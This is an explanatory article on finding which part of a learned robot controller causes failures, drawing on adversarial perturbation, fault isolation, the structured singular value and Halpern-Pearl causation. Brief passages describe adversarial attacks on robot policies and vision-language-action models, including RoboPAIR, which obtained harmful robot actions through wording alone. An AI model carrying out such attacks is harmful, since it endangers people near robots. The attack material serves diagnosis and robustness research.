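# Using Adversarial Perturbation to Find Which Part of a Learned Robot Controller Causes Its Failures

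## The parts of a robot controller and what it means to perturb them

A robot controller is everything between a robot's sensors and motors that decides how the robot moves. In a learned controller, a neural network called the policy makes some or all of these decisions. It takes in observations, such as camera images and joint angles, and outputs actions, such as target positions for the joints. Engineers train the policy instead of writing its rules by hand, usually on simulated practice or recordings of people operating the robot. As a result, nobody can read the program to find out why the robot fell over or missed a cup.

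In adversarial perturbation, an experimenter disturbs one point of the controller, often with the most damaging small disturbance that a search can find, and observes what goes wrong. Security researchers first used the technique to show that an attacker could make a network fail. Some roboticists now use it to find which part of a controller causes its failures, so that they can repair only that part.

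### One cycle of the control loop

*Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's work as a continuous sense-act cycle. The robot estimates the state of its body and surroundings from sensor readings, then computes commands from that estimate. Its motors turn the commands into torques, which press its feet or hands against its surroundings. This changes the next sensor readings, which closes the loop.

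*Mind the Phase* (2026) gives the timing for Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Spot sends a packet of data on the state of its joints and body about 333 times a second. Some of this data comes from state estimation, which works out the robot's position, tilt and speed from noisy readings. For example, the body's speed is estimated from the movement of the legs, a method called odometry. After every sixth packet, about 55 times a second, the policy computes new targets for the joints. A simple feedback loop on board handles actuation, which means carrying out these commands. It drives each joint toward its target with a torque that grows with the remaining error, minus a damping term that grows with the joint's speed.

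A robot arm runs the same cycle on different inputs. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy π0.5-DROID as a point of comparison. This policy runs 15 cycles a second and takes images from two cameras, a written instruction, and the current joint and gripper positions. Roboticists call such readings of the robot's own body proprioception. A large network that turns images and an instruction into actions is called a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

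In clear cases, a fault at each stage produces a recognizable kind of failure. When perception fails, the arm may perform a sensible action on the wrong object. In *Leap-VLA* (2026), which tested a VLA model under altered conditions, a dark table texture was enough to make the arm handle a distractor bowl and leave the target bowl where it was. A bad state estimate can make a walking robot correct for a tilt it does not have. A bad decision can produce competent movement toward the wrong goal. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) saw the command "put sponge in pot" set off a dish-cleaning routine. Actuation faults look like weakness or imprecision, and Shen and colleagues report that tracking errors of less than a centimetre can be enough to spoil a grasp.

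Most failures are hard to trace to a single part. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) lists possible causes of a single mishap, a robot grasping a sharp object wrongly, that would all look the same to an onlooker. The system may have failed to identify the sharp edge because of poor light or a blocked camera. The arm may have drifted because of motor noise, a failed motor or a slip by the human operator. Something may also have been in the way, which poor light or a blocked camera could explain as well.

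The labels people give to failures reflect this. Zhang and colleagues annotated 180 failures of four manipulation policies. About three quarters of the labels name what the arm did: it closed in the wrong place (32%), let go at the wrong moment (18%), drifted off course (15%) or did the wrong task (10%). The rest name something inside the controller, such as misaligned perception (9%). The team suggests causes for the first group, such as noisy depth readings for missed grasps and controller latency for mistimed releases, but concedes that many of the scenes are hard to trace to a single root cause.

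### Modular systems and end-to-end policies

An engineer's ability to trace a failure depends a good deal on the controller's architecture. A modular system consists of separate programs whose intermediate outputs people can read and replace. An end-to-end policy is a single network that maps sensor data to actions, with no labelled boundary between perception and decision.

Shen and colleagues built a modular system called TiPToP. Its perception module turns a stereo image and the instruction into a 3D model of the objects, candidate grasps and a formal goal. A planning module searches for a collision-free sequence of movements, and an execution module follows it. The system failed in 55 of 173 trials, and the team assigned every failure to a component: 31 to grasps that missed or slipped, 13 to wrongly reconstructed object shapes, 6 to the vision-language model that detects the objects,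 and 5 to the planner. They say that assigning failures this way is difficult for an end-to-end policy, which has no labeled parts between the image and the joint command.

The count is somewhat less firm than it looks. TiPToP takes one picture and then carries out its plan without looking again, so errors travel in only one direction and are unusually easy to trace. Shen and colleagues think a second attempt would have rescued many of the failed grasps. The readable outputs don't show whether to blame those failures on the component that proposed the grasp or on the execution module, which never retries.

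Walking robots often fall in between. In *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026), the learned policy is one program among several. A state estimator sends it a filtered estimate of the robot's state, and a faster low-level controller turns its joint targets into motor commands. The low-level controller reads the joint encoders and inertial sensor directly, so an error in the filtered estimate affects the motors only through the targets that the policy sets.

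### Budgets, random noise and the worst case

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to some quantity in the loop that a search procedure has picked for the damage it does. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the search as an optimisation problem. For a network f and an input x, find the altered input x′ that

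maximises L(f(x), f(x′)) subject to ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

where L measures how far the output has moved. The number ε is the budget, the largest change that the experimenter permits. A common choice limits every input separately, so that no pixel may change by more than ε. The adversary is whatever does the searching. It may follow the network's own gradients, send the network many trial inputs and keep the worst, or be a second network with training of its own.

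On a robot, the budget also needs to limit how fast the disturbance can change and keep it realistic. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who trained an adversary against a walking robot in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, give the example of applying a 10,000-newton force to a 50-kilogram robot. The robot would certainly fall, but nobody would learn anything about its controller.

A linear function shows why the worst-case perturbation has a much larger effect than random noise of the same size. Let the output be a sum of d inputs, each multiplied by a weight of size m. An adversary that moves every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the output by ε·m·d, because the changes add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so they typically shift the output by only ε·m·√d. With 28,224 pixel values, the input size in early experiments on Atari games,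 the worst-case shift is 168 times the typical random one. Neural networks are not linear, but many are close enough to linear over small changes for the same argument to apply.

The gap is just as clear on hardware. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three learned policies on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to pick a piece of foam off a soft dummy and drop it in a container.

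| Policy | Success, clean images | Success, random noise | Success, optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Each figure is based on ten trials, so a drop of 0.1 is a difference of one trial and means little. The noisy images and the optimised ones were about equally close to the originals by a standard measure of image similarity. The attacker had full access to the policy's weights, as an engineer testing the controller would, though a stranger on the network normally wouldn't have that access.

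Both kinds of test can mislead someone looking for the cause of failures. Random noise can miss a weakness that appears only in a small region of the input space. A worst-case search is good at finding such regions, but the robot may never encounter them in operation, in which case the weakness did not contribute to the failures that prompted the search.

### Where a disturbance can enter

The entry point is the place in the loop where the experimenter injects the disturbance. There are five main ones.

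| Entry point | What the experimenter changes | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The camera image or terrain scan on its way to the policy | The actual scene |
| Proprioception | The reported joint angles, tilt or gripper position | The robot's actual posture |
| Instructions | The wording of the task | The scene and all sensor readings |
| Actions | The command on its way from the policy to the motors | The observation behind that command |
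| Physical world | Friction, payload, a push, a drawer left half open | The controller's software |

Schott and colleagues distinguish false observations from changes in the robot's dynamics. A false observation doesn't change the true state of the world, so it affects the run only if it changes the action the policy chooses. A change in the dynamics directly alters the robot's next state, and through it the rest of the run.

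Experimenters can perturb the physical entry point through the robot's hardware as well as through the scene. FailBench, the simulation benchmark in *Failing Gracefully* (2026), can loosen a joint, shut down an actuator or disable the gripper mid-run, and it can add noise or a slowly growing bias to the robot's sensors. Language became a separate entry point once robots began to take written commands. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats images and instructions as separate channels. It describes RoboPAIR, an attack on robots controlled by language models, which obtained harmful actions through wording alone, with success rates that often reached 100%.

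### The first attacks on policies

This line of work began with video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took policies that played four Atari games well and altered the screen image before it reached the network. They computed the alteration in one step, changing every pixel by ε in whichever direction most reduced the policy's preference for its best action. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can represent, often cut the score by half or more. When they instead allowed large changes to a few pixels, the best attack on Pong drew a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed against one policy often also harmed policies that had been trained differently.

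A game screen has no mass or friction. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, brought these in during the same year, with simulated walkers and a balancing pole. They wrote the loop as two equations:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ; μ) + ν and oₜ = g(sₜ) + ω

Here s is the true state, a the action and o the observation. An adversary could alter the physical parameters μ, such as mass and friction, by up to half their normal value. It could also disturb the state through ν, or only the observation through ω. Policies trained in the ordinary way were fragile to changes in both state and physics. The perturbation budgets used in image research do not carry over directly, because pixels all share one scale, whereas a robot's state mixes angles with velocities, and one fixed step size does not suit both.

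In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) attacked a policy's actions instead of its observations. They trained an adversary to add small amounts to a simulated robot's commands so that the robot would drive to the adversary's goal instead of its own. In the simpler of two environments, the better version of the adversary made the robot reach the adversary's goal about 11 times per episode and its own goal less than once. Lee and colleagues nevertheless expect attacks on actions to be harder than attacks on observations. The policy still receives true observations, so at the next step a good policy tends to steer back and cancel part of the disturbance. A robot that performs well despite corrupted commands may therefore do so because its policy compensates, so its success is weak evidence that the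 motors are sound.

### From security to diagnosis

A security researcher can stop once the robot fails, but diagnosis also requires working out what the failure reveals about the controller. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) explicitly makes this shift from attack to diagnosis for game-playing policies. Its method collects the directions in which a policy's choice is most sensitive over many game screens, extracts the direction they have most in common, and displays it as an image of where the policy is fragile. Shi and colleagues similarly attacked their walking robot to find weaknesses and then remove them through training.

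Diagnosis requires a more carefully designed experiment. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) starts from a successful run, copies the state just before a step of the task, changes exactly one factor, and holds the rest fixed. It discards any case in which more than one factor changed. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) compares adversarial disturbances of the camera image with matched ordinary ones, such as a plain obstruction, to tell whether the harm comes from the adversarial design or only from the disturbance's size and duration. Sometimes a simple comparison helps. In the failure that *Leap-VLA* shows on an original task, the robot's grip slips. Under altered instructions, the robot tended to revert to the task from its training, and in both recorded failures of "turn off the stove" it turned the stove on. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that the hand did not cause these failures.

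Identifying the part responsible for a failure is harder than this example suggests, because the disturbance may enter through a different part. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) attacked world-action models, networks that predict how the scene will develop as well as what the robot should do, by altering only the camera image. The strongest attack cut one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%. Another version also penalised changes to the predicted scene, and the actions could still go wrong while the prediction stayed close to normal. In those cases the failure was not simply a loss of information about the scene, since the model still predicted roughly the right future. The weakness seems to lie somewhere on the way from image to action, but even that is not certain, because the action may depend on visual details that the prediction does not need.

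Suppose an experimenter adds two degrees of false tilt to a walking robot's state estimate, and the robot falls. The perturbation enters at state estimation, but the estimator may be excellent and never err by two degrees in normal use. The policy may overreact to an error that a better policy would recover from, or it may respond sensibly but command a quick step that the motors are too slow to deliver. The fall is consistent with all three possibilities, and each calls for a different repair.

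## How an error at one point spreads through the control loop

Control engineers faced this problem long before anyone trained a policy. When an aircraft or a chemical plant malfunctions, they need to know whether to repair a sensor, a motor or the control law. Feedback makes this hard to judge from the behaviour alone, because an error that enters at one point affects every signal in the loop within a cycle or two. Even a loop that can be written on one line shows most of the difficulty.

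### A robot on a rail

Suppose a robot moves along a rail and should stay at position 0. At each time step t, the controller reads the position x and commands a move u in the opposite direction, scaled by a gain k:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d, with u(t) = −k(x(t) + n)

Here n is a constant sensor bias, so the sensor reads x + n instead of x. The constant d is an actuator bias, an unwanted extra movement that the motor adds at every step. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = (1 − k)x(t) − kn + d. For any gain between 0 and 2 the robot settles down, and setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) gives its resting place:

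x* = −n + d/k

The sensor bias shifts the robot by −n at any gain, because the controller brings the sensor reading, not the position, to zero. The actuator bias shifts it by d/k, because the robot comes to rest where the correction cancels the unwanted movement, and a higher gain produces that correction at a smaller distance. The results below use a sensor bias of 2 cm and an actuator bias of 0.5 cm per step.

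| Gain k | Shift from the sensor bias alone | Shift from the actuator bias alone | Part that looks weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2 cm | +5 cm | Actuator |
| 0.25 | −2 cm | +2 cm | Neither |
| 0.5 | −2 cm | +1 cm | Sensor |

The sensor and the motor are the same in every row, so an experimenter who perturbs each part in turn and ranks the parts by the resulting damage is partly measuring the gain. In a learned controller, training sets the equivalent of k, and the policy may react more strongly in some situations than in others. A ranking from one policy may not hold for another on the same robot.

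In the middle row, where the gain is 0.25, the two biases cancel if both are present, and the robot stands exactly at 0. Recalibrating the sensor would then make the robot miss its target by 2 cm. Theories of actual causation try to address cases like this.

### What the controller's log records

The controller's own log contains the readings, y = x + n, and the commands u. Once the robot has settled, these are

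y* = d/k and u* = −d

The actuator bias appears in both the logged error and the logged effort, but the sensor bias appears in neither. If the sensor bias is the only fault, the log records zero error and zero effort, as it would for a healthy robot on target, even though the real robot is 2 cm away.

Seeing the moment when the fault begins doesn't help much either. If the sensor bias appears suddenly while the robot is at 0, the reading jumps to n and then shrinks by a factor of 1 − k at each step. Shoving a healthy robot sideways by n would produce the same readings and commands, even though the robot returns to 0 after the shove and travels to −n after the sensor fault. Distinguishing the two takes information from outside the loop, such as a second sensor or a tape measure. This is one advantage of simulation, where the true position is always available.

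Better control can hide faults more thoroughly. Many industrial controllers add an integral term, which keeps growing as long as the reading differs from zero. On the rail, this term would completely remove the actuator bias's effect on the robot's position, leaving a steady command of −d as the only sign of the bias. *Input design for active fault diagnosis* (Heirung and Mesbah, 2019) describes the general problem that feedback controllers, which exist partly to compensate for variations in the system, can mask the effects of faults, including small ones that later grow into failures.

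### Residuals and fault signatures

Fault detection and isolation is the engineering discipline that deals with such problems. In *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026) distinguish detection (establishing that something is wrong), isolation (finding the source) and estimation (working out the fault's size and how it changes over time). The basic tool for all three is the residual, a signal that engineers compute from known commands and readings and that stays near zero as long as the system is healthy.

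For the robot on the rail, a natural residual is the movement according to the sensor minus the movement that the controller commanded:

r(t) = y(t+1) − y(t) − u(t)

If the actuator bias d and the sensor bias n can vary over time, substitution gives r(t) = d(t) + n(t+1) − n(t). A constant actuator bias therefore keeps the residual at d, while a constant sensor bias affects the residual only at the step when it first appears and then cancels out.

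One residual is rarely enough to isolate a fault. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Varga, 2019) describes the standard method for linear systems, which uses several residuals that each respond to some faults but not others. The engineer records these responses in a table, with a one where a residual responds to a fault and a zero where it doesn't. The column below each fault is its signature. If the robot on the rail has a second position sensor, which may also be biased, the table looks like this.

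| Residual | Actuator bias | Bias in sensor 1 | Bias in sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement according to sensor 1, minus command | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Movement according to sensor 2, minus command | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensor 1 minus sensor 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three columns differ, so the pattern of alarms identifies the fault as long as there is only one. Any two faults together set off all three alarms, so the pattern can't show which two occurred. When a sensor bias is constant, the alarms in the first two rows last only one step. An engineer who arrives later can see that two sensors disagree, but not which one is wrong.

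According to Varga, isolating any combination of simultaneous faults in a linear system generally requires at least as many measurements as there are possible faults and unknown disturbances combined. Neither robot meets this condition, since the original had one measurement for two possible faults and the robot with two sensors has two measurements for three.

### Faults that look alike

With one sensor, no processing of the log can distinguish some pairs of faults. Suppose the sensor drifts by an amount c at every step instead of having a constant bias. Then n(t+1) − n(t) equals c, and the residual is the same as with an actuator bias of c. The readings and commands are also the same, settling at c/k and −c respectively. But the robot with the biased actuator stands still, slightly off target, while the one with the drifting sensor creeps along the rail for as long as the drift continues.

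*Multiple Faults Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2020) calls this situation dynamical inseparability. The residual depends only on the sum of the actuator fault and a filtered version of the sensor fault, and no linear filter can separate the two. An engineer may still be able to decide between them from outside knowledge, for example that this type of sensor never drifts so fast, but the diagnosis then rests on that knowledge and not on the data.

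Taheri, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning*, extend the analysis to nonlinear systems in which sensors and actuators may fail at the same time. They stack the sensor readings and their rates of change into one vector, which a small fault pushes in a particular direction. They prove that an engineer can isolate a fault from the others exactly when its direction is not a linear combination of the other faults' directions. This means that the smallest angle between its direction and the space spanned by the others is greater than zero. A very small angle would meet this condition, but sensor noise would make the fault hard to isolate in practice.

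The condition applies to one operating point at a time. Two faults may have distinct effects while a robot is turning and the same effect while it stands still, so a diagnosis can depend on what the robot was doing. The condition also compares faults only with each other, not with ordinary changes in the robot's true state. On the rail, the shove was such a change, and it looked like a sensor fault.

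### Choosing a test input

If normal operation doesn't provide enough information, an engineer can disturb the system on purpose, which is called active fault diagnosis. Heirung and Mesbah give the example of a driver on a straight road at constant speed, who has no indication of whether the brakes work until they tap the pedal.

*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) gives a minimal mathematical example. A system has two actuators, and either both are healthy or the second works at half strength. As long as the second command stays at zero, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Any other command u₂ makes the predicted movements differ by u₂/2. The paper generalises this into a measure of diagnosability, which is the average squared gap between the readings predicted by the true model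 and by its closest alternative, scaled by the uncertainty of the prediction. If the measure is zero, identification is impossible with those commands. The paper's active method chooses commands that widen the gap. In simulations of a pair of water tanks and a satellite orbiting Mars, it was faster than passive monitoring and made fewer wrong identifications.

A Bayesian method divides probability among the faults on its list, so if the true fault is missing, it may assign high probability to a wrong one. This matters for learned controllers because a policy that has learned the wrong habit is much harder to model than a half-strength motor. If the list has no model of such a policy, the method will tend to attribute the failure to the hardware. Kong and colleagues also add a statistical test that can reject every hypothesis on the list, in which case the method returns no diagnosis.

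Probing has limits too. On the rail, an extra command moves the reading by the same amount whether or not the sensor has a constant bias, so no test command can reveal the bias, though one would immediately reveal a motor at half strength. To find the bias, the engineer would have to compare the reading with a known position, for example by driving the robot against a stop at the end of the rail.

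Active diagnosis and adversarial perturbation both inject disturbances. An adversary looks for the disturbance that does the most damage, while an engineer doing active diagnosis looks for one where the competing explanations predict the most different results. That disturbance may be mild. For the walking robot that fell after two degrees of false tilt, a smaller false tilt might have left it standing and still shown whether the motors kept up with the policy's commands.

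Test inputs take time and can endanger the robot, so Heirung and Mesbah count a fault as diagnosable only if the necessary data can be generated without breaking safety limits. Sheikhi and colleagues consider active diagnosis promising but underexplored, and note that finding the best test input often means solving an intractable optimisation problem.

### Diagnosing a spacecraft's camera

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to perception, where a fault cannot usually be written as a number added to a reading. The framework condenses a camera system's output into a few reliability tests, such as how many visual features the system detects, how many stay in the same place in the image, how sharp the image is, and how far the estimated position jumps between frames. Several faults can trigger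 the same test, so a single alarm is not enough to identify the cause.

The method therefore considers hypothetical faults, using a model to predict the results of the reliability tests if a given fault were present and the robot took a given action. The model treats the fault as an intervention, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, by setting it by hand and cutting the links from its usual causes. Poor visibility, for instance, tends to occur in certain positions, so a plain correlation would mix the effect of the position with the effect of the fault. After each new observation, the method uses Bayes' rule to shift probability toward the faults under which that observation was most likely.

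The active version also chooses the next action. It scores each command by how far the predicted test results under a fault differ from those of a healthy system and from those under the other faults. Han and colleagues call the sum of these differences Effective Information. The active version uses a tree search to look for high-scoring commands, giving more weight to the faults that currently seem likely and subtracting a penalty if the robot strays too far from its planned path.

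The experiments used a simulated spacecraft with a single camera, which navigates around an asteroid modelled on Apophis and can turn to get a more informative view. The three faults were a rapidly moving scene, a damaged lens that fills part of the image with random pixels, and a region where extreme lighting hides most features. When the faults were severe, every method, including a simple set of fixed thresholds, identified them within 0.4 seconds. Only the active method succeeded when they were mild. The passive version missed the mild motion fault, and random movements of the spacecraft worked less well than chosen ones. The same fault produced different test results from different viewpoints, which helps explain why fixed thresholds were unreliable.

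The results support choosing the test input, at least for faults that are hard to see. However, they come from three simulated scenarios, and the same simulator generated the predictions for each hypothesis, so the method had a more accurate model of the faults than it would probably have in space. The method also assumes that only one fault is present at a time.

A more basic limitation for attribution is that all three hypotheses are perception faults. The method can distinguish a broken lens from bad lighting, but it was not built to tell whether the camera or the controller is at fault. In the moving-scene case, the original disturbance was a torque that set the spacecraft spinning, but the method attributed it to perception, where the symptoms appeared.

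### Why testing one channel at a time can mislead

The examples so far have mostly involved one fault at a time, but testing each part of a controller separately can badly mislead an experimenter. *Multivariable Feedback Control* (Skogestad and Postlethwaite, 2005) gives a standard example, taken from earlier work by the control theorist John Doyle. A satellite spins about one axis, and two motors control its rotation about the other two, at rates x₁ and x₂. The spin couples these rates with a strength a, here 10, so each continually affects the other.

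The controller sends each motor a command that cancels the coupling exactly and also slows the rotation. With perfect motors, each rate simply dies away by itself. Now let the motors deliver slightly more or less than the controller commands, with relative errors δ₁ and δ₂. Part of the coupling returns:

ẋ₁ = −(1+δ₁)x₁ − 10·δ₁·x₂

ẋ₂ = 10·δ₂·x₁ − (1+δ₂)x₂

The dot stands for the rate of change. The stability of this pair of equations depends on the polynomial

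s² + (2+δ₁+δ₂)s + 1+δ₁+δ₂+101·δ₁·δ₂

and the satellite is stable exactly when the coefficient of s and the constant term are both positive.

If only one motor is in error, the product δ₁·δ₂ is zero, so the constant term is 1 plus the error. This stays positive until the motor loses all its strength, and an error that makes the motor stronger is harmless at any size. If both motors are in error, the last term is no longer zero, and its factor of 101 makes it large.

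| Error in motor 1 | Error in motor 2 | Constant term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90% | 0 | 0.10 | Stable |
| +500% | 0 | 6.00 | Stable |
| +15% | +15% | 3.57 | Stable |
| +15% | −15% | −1.27 | Unstable |

For equal and opposite errors, the limit is 1/√101, or just under 10%. In the two equations, an error in motor 1 makes x₂ affect x₁, and an error in motor 2 makes x₁ affect x₂. Either error alone creates no new feedback loop, but together they create one that opposes disturbances if the errors have the same sign and amplifies them if the signs are opposite.

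An engineer who tested the motors separately would have found excellent safety margins in both. MathWorks, which makes widely used control software, concludes from the same satellite in its documentation that a weak margin in one loop is a real warning, but strong margins in every loop do not show that the whole system is robust. A learned walking controller that fell only under combined disturbances suggests that the problem also occurs outside textbook examples.

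The example also shows why it can be hard to say which part is responsible. Suppose the satellite tumbles when one motor has an error of +15% and the other −15%. Correcting either motor would stabilise it, so there is no reason to blame one over the other. A new control law that did not rely on exact cancellation might also work, without changes to either motor.

Errors in different subsystems can combine in the same way. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a distillation column whose controller stays stable with errors of up to 100% in its actuators. By the same calculation, it tolerates equally large errors in its output gains, which affect the controller as if its sensors read too high or too low. When both kinds of error are present, some combinations of just over 12% make the column unstable. They admit that their model of the column is very crude, but the calculation shows that sensors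 and actuators can each pass separate tests with a wide margin while a small error in both causes a failure.

### The structured singular value

Testing every combination of errors by trial and error would take very long and might still miss the worst one. Doyle introduced a measure for this purpose, the structured singular value, written μ, in *Analysis of feedback systems with structured uncertainties* (1982). Michael Safonov published its inverse as a stability margin in the same issue of the same journal. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it as

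μ(M) = 1 / min{ σ̄(Δ) : det(I − MΔ) = 0 }

The matrix M describes everything in the loop except the unknown errors. The errors are in Δ, which has a separate block for each place where an error can enter. This layout is the "structure" in the name. The size of Δ, written σ̄(Δ), is the size of its largest block. The determinant reaches zero at the border of instability, so μ is the inverse of the size of the smallest Δ that destabilises the loop, and a large μ means that small errors can destabilise it.

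An error in only one of the satellite's motors has to reach 100% to destabilise it, so μ is 1 for each motor. When both motors have errors, the smallest destabilising size is 9.95%, so μ is about 10. Skogestad and Postlethwaite prove that the joint value for two perturbations is at least as large as the larger of the separate values, but the separate values don't limit how much larger it can be. For the satellite, the joint value is √(1+a²), so it grows with the coupling strength a while the separate values stay at 1.

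Accounting for the structure of the errors keeps the answer from being too pessimistic. A cruder test would include cases where an error in motor 1 depends on the command to motor 2, which does not happen if the motors are physically separate. In another distillation example from the textbook, the cruder test wrongly indicates that the system might become unstable, while μ shows that it will not. Computing μ exactly can be difficult, but engineers can usually find upper and lower bounds for it. When the errors may shift the timing of a signal as well as its size, the standard upper bound equals μ for up to three full blocks. With more blocks, the largest overestimate known to Skogestad and Postlethwaite was about 15%.

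### What does not carry over to neural policies

This analysis depends on a linear model, in which one fixed matrix describes how signals travel around the loop. A neural policy has no such matrix. An engineer can approximate the policy by a linear function near one state, and the resulting μ may be informative for small errors around that state. But a walking robot's dynamics change whenever a foot lands, and an arm's change when its gripper closes on an object. The engineer then needs a new approximation, and a good μ at every moment does not guarantee that the whole run will succeed.

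The structured singular value also concerns a different kind of failure, the loss of stability. A system is stable, roughly, if disturbances die away, so an arm that smoothly picks up the wrong bowl is still stable. Even in linear systems, stability doesn't guarantee good performance. With actuator errors of 20%, the distillation column remains stable, but its two outputs climb to about 2.5 before settling at their targets of 1 and 0.

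To write down Δ, the engineer also has to list where errors can enter and how large they may be. This can be done for motor strength or sensor gain, but an end-to-end policy has no obvious place for a block representing perception errors that arise inside the network.

An engineer can prove that no pair of motor errors below 9.95% will destabilise the linear satellite. For a neural policy, an engineer can usually only search for damaging disturbances, which gives a weaker result. If an adversary makes the robot fall with a disturbance of a certain size, the smallest damaging disturbance is no larger than that. If the adversary fails, a better search might still succeed, and the same is true when an experimenter perturbs two entry points together and sees no failure.

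## What counts as the cause of a single failure

The satellite with two faulty motors would not have tumbled if either motor had delivered the right strength. Under what lawyers call the but-for test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Both motor errors meet this test, so both caused the tumble.

To apply the test to a robot, an investigator reruns the failure with one component corrected and everything else unchanged, then checks whether the robot still fails. The rerun is necessary because, as *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out for software agents, a label given to a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies the failure. In one labelling scheme, for example, failures to verify the work were also common in successful runs. Zhang and colleagues' labels for their 180 failed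 manipulation runs have the same limitation.

*WhatIf* (2026) applies the test to a robot arm's choice of action. Its method infers the physical conditions ξ of the failed attempt, then searches for the action that would have done best under them. The regret R is the expected advantage of that action, a_cf, over the action the robot took, a_F:

R = E[A(a_cf; a_F, ξ)] ≥ 0

If R is zero, no action could have avoided the failure in that situation, so the robot's decision did not cause it. If R is positive, a better action existed, but the part that makes decisions may still work correctly. For example, a robot that misreads its camera image may choose the best action for the scene it wrongly perceives.

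### How backups defeat the but-for test

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Nearly everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle, but her throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without it.

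Billy's throw is a backup, something that would have produced the same result if the real cause had been absent. Robot failures can have backups too. Suppose a policy opens the gripper too early and drops a cup, just before the gripper's motor would have lost power. If the investigator corrects the policy and reruns the task, the cup still falls a moment later.

Halpern proves that any single event that passes the but-for test also counts as a cause under his more elaborate definition. So if correcting a component prevents the failure, that component was a cause, but if the robot still fails, either the component was not a cause or another fault may have produced the failure in its place. The same applies to substitution tests, which replace one module's output with a correct one.

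### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of causation in 2001 that deals with backups, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the simplified version, an event is an actual cause of a failure if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the failure both happened.
- The failure would not have happened if the event had been different, provided that certain other things stayed as they actually were.
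- No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions by itself.

To write this in symbols, let M be a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others, and u the outside circumstances. Let φ stand for the failure. The notation [X ← x′] means setting X to x′ by hand and recomputing everything that depends on it. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if

AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ

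AC2: for some set of variables W with actual values w*, and some alternative value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ

AC3: no strict subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the model on its left. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Otherwise, the investigator holds the variables in W fixed so that the change in X does not affect them.

In the bottle example, the model needs variables for who throws and for whose rock hits. Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. With that fact held fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, because whichever variables W holds fixed, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws.

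The 2001 version also allowed W to be set to values that it never had, which led to odd results. Suppose A loads a gun for B, who never fires it, and C then shoots and kills a prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading is a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. The 2015 version uses only what B and C actually did, so A's loading is not a cause.

The verdict still depends on which variables the model contains. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. If the model has variables only for the lightning, the match and the fire, neither the lightning nor the match is a cause by itself, but the two together are. If the model also has variables for how the fire came about (by lightning alone, by the match alone or by both), the lightning and the match are each a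 cause. Halpern defends this by arguing that someone who includes the mechanism presumably cares about it. Two investigators who divide the same robot controller into different components can therefore reach different verdicts without either making a mistake.

Some cases also require a judgement about what is normal. On the rail, the sensor bias and the actuator bias had cancelled, so recalibrating the sensor made the robot miss its target by 2 cm. Both the recalibration and the actuator bias pass the but-for test. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed an extension that disregards a counterfactual if it is less normal than what actually happened. Undoing the recalibration would bring back a faulty sensor, so that counterfactual doesn't count. Removing the actuator bias would give the robot a properly working motor, so the actuator bias remains the only cause. Most engineers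 would probably agree, but the answer depends on a view of how the parts ought to work.

Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and settles for showing that his is useful.

### Degree of responsibility

An actual cause with one backup and an actual cause with ten count equally under this definition. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. Their degree of responsibility depends on how many other things would have to change before the outcome hinged on the event in question. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, and each vote has responsibility 1/6. In symbols, the degree is

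1/(N + 1)

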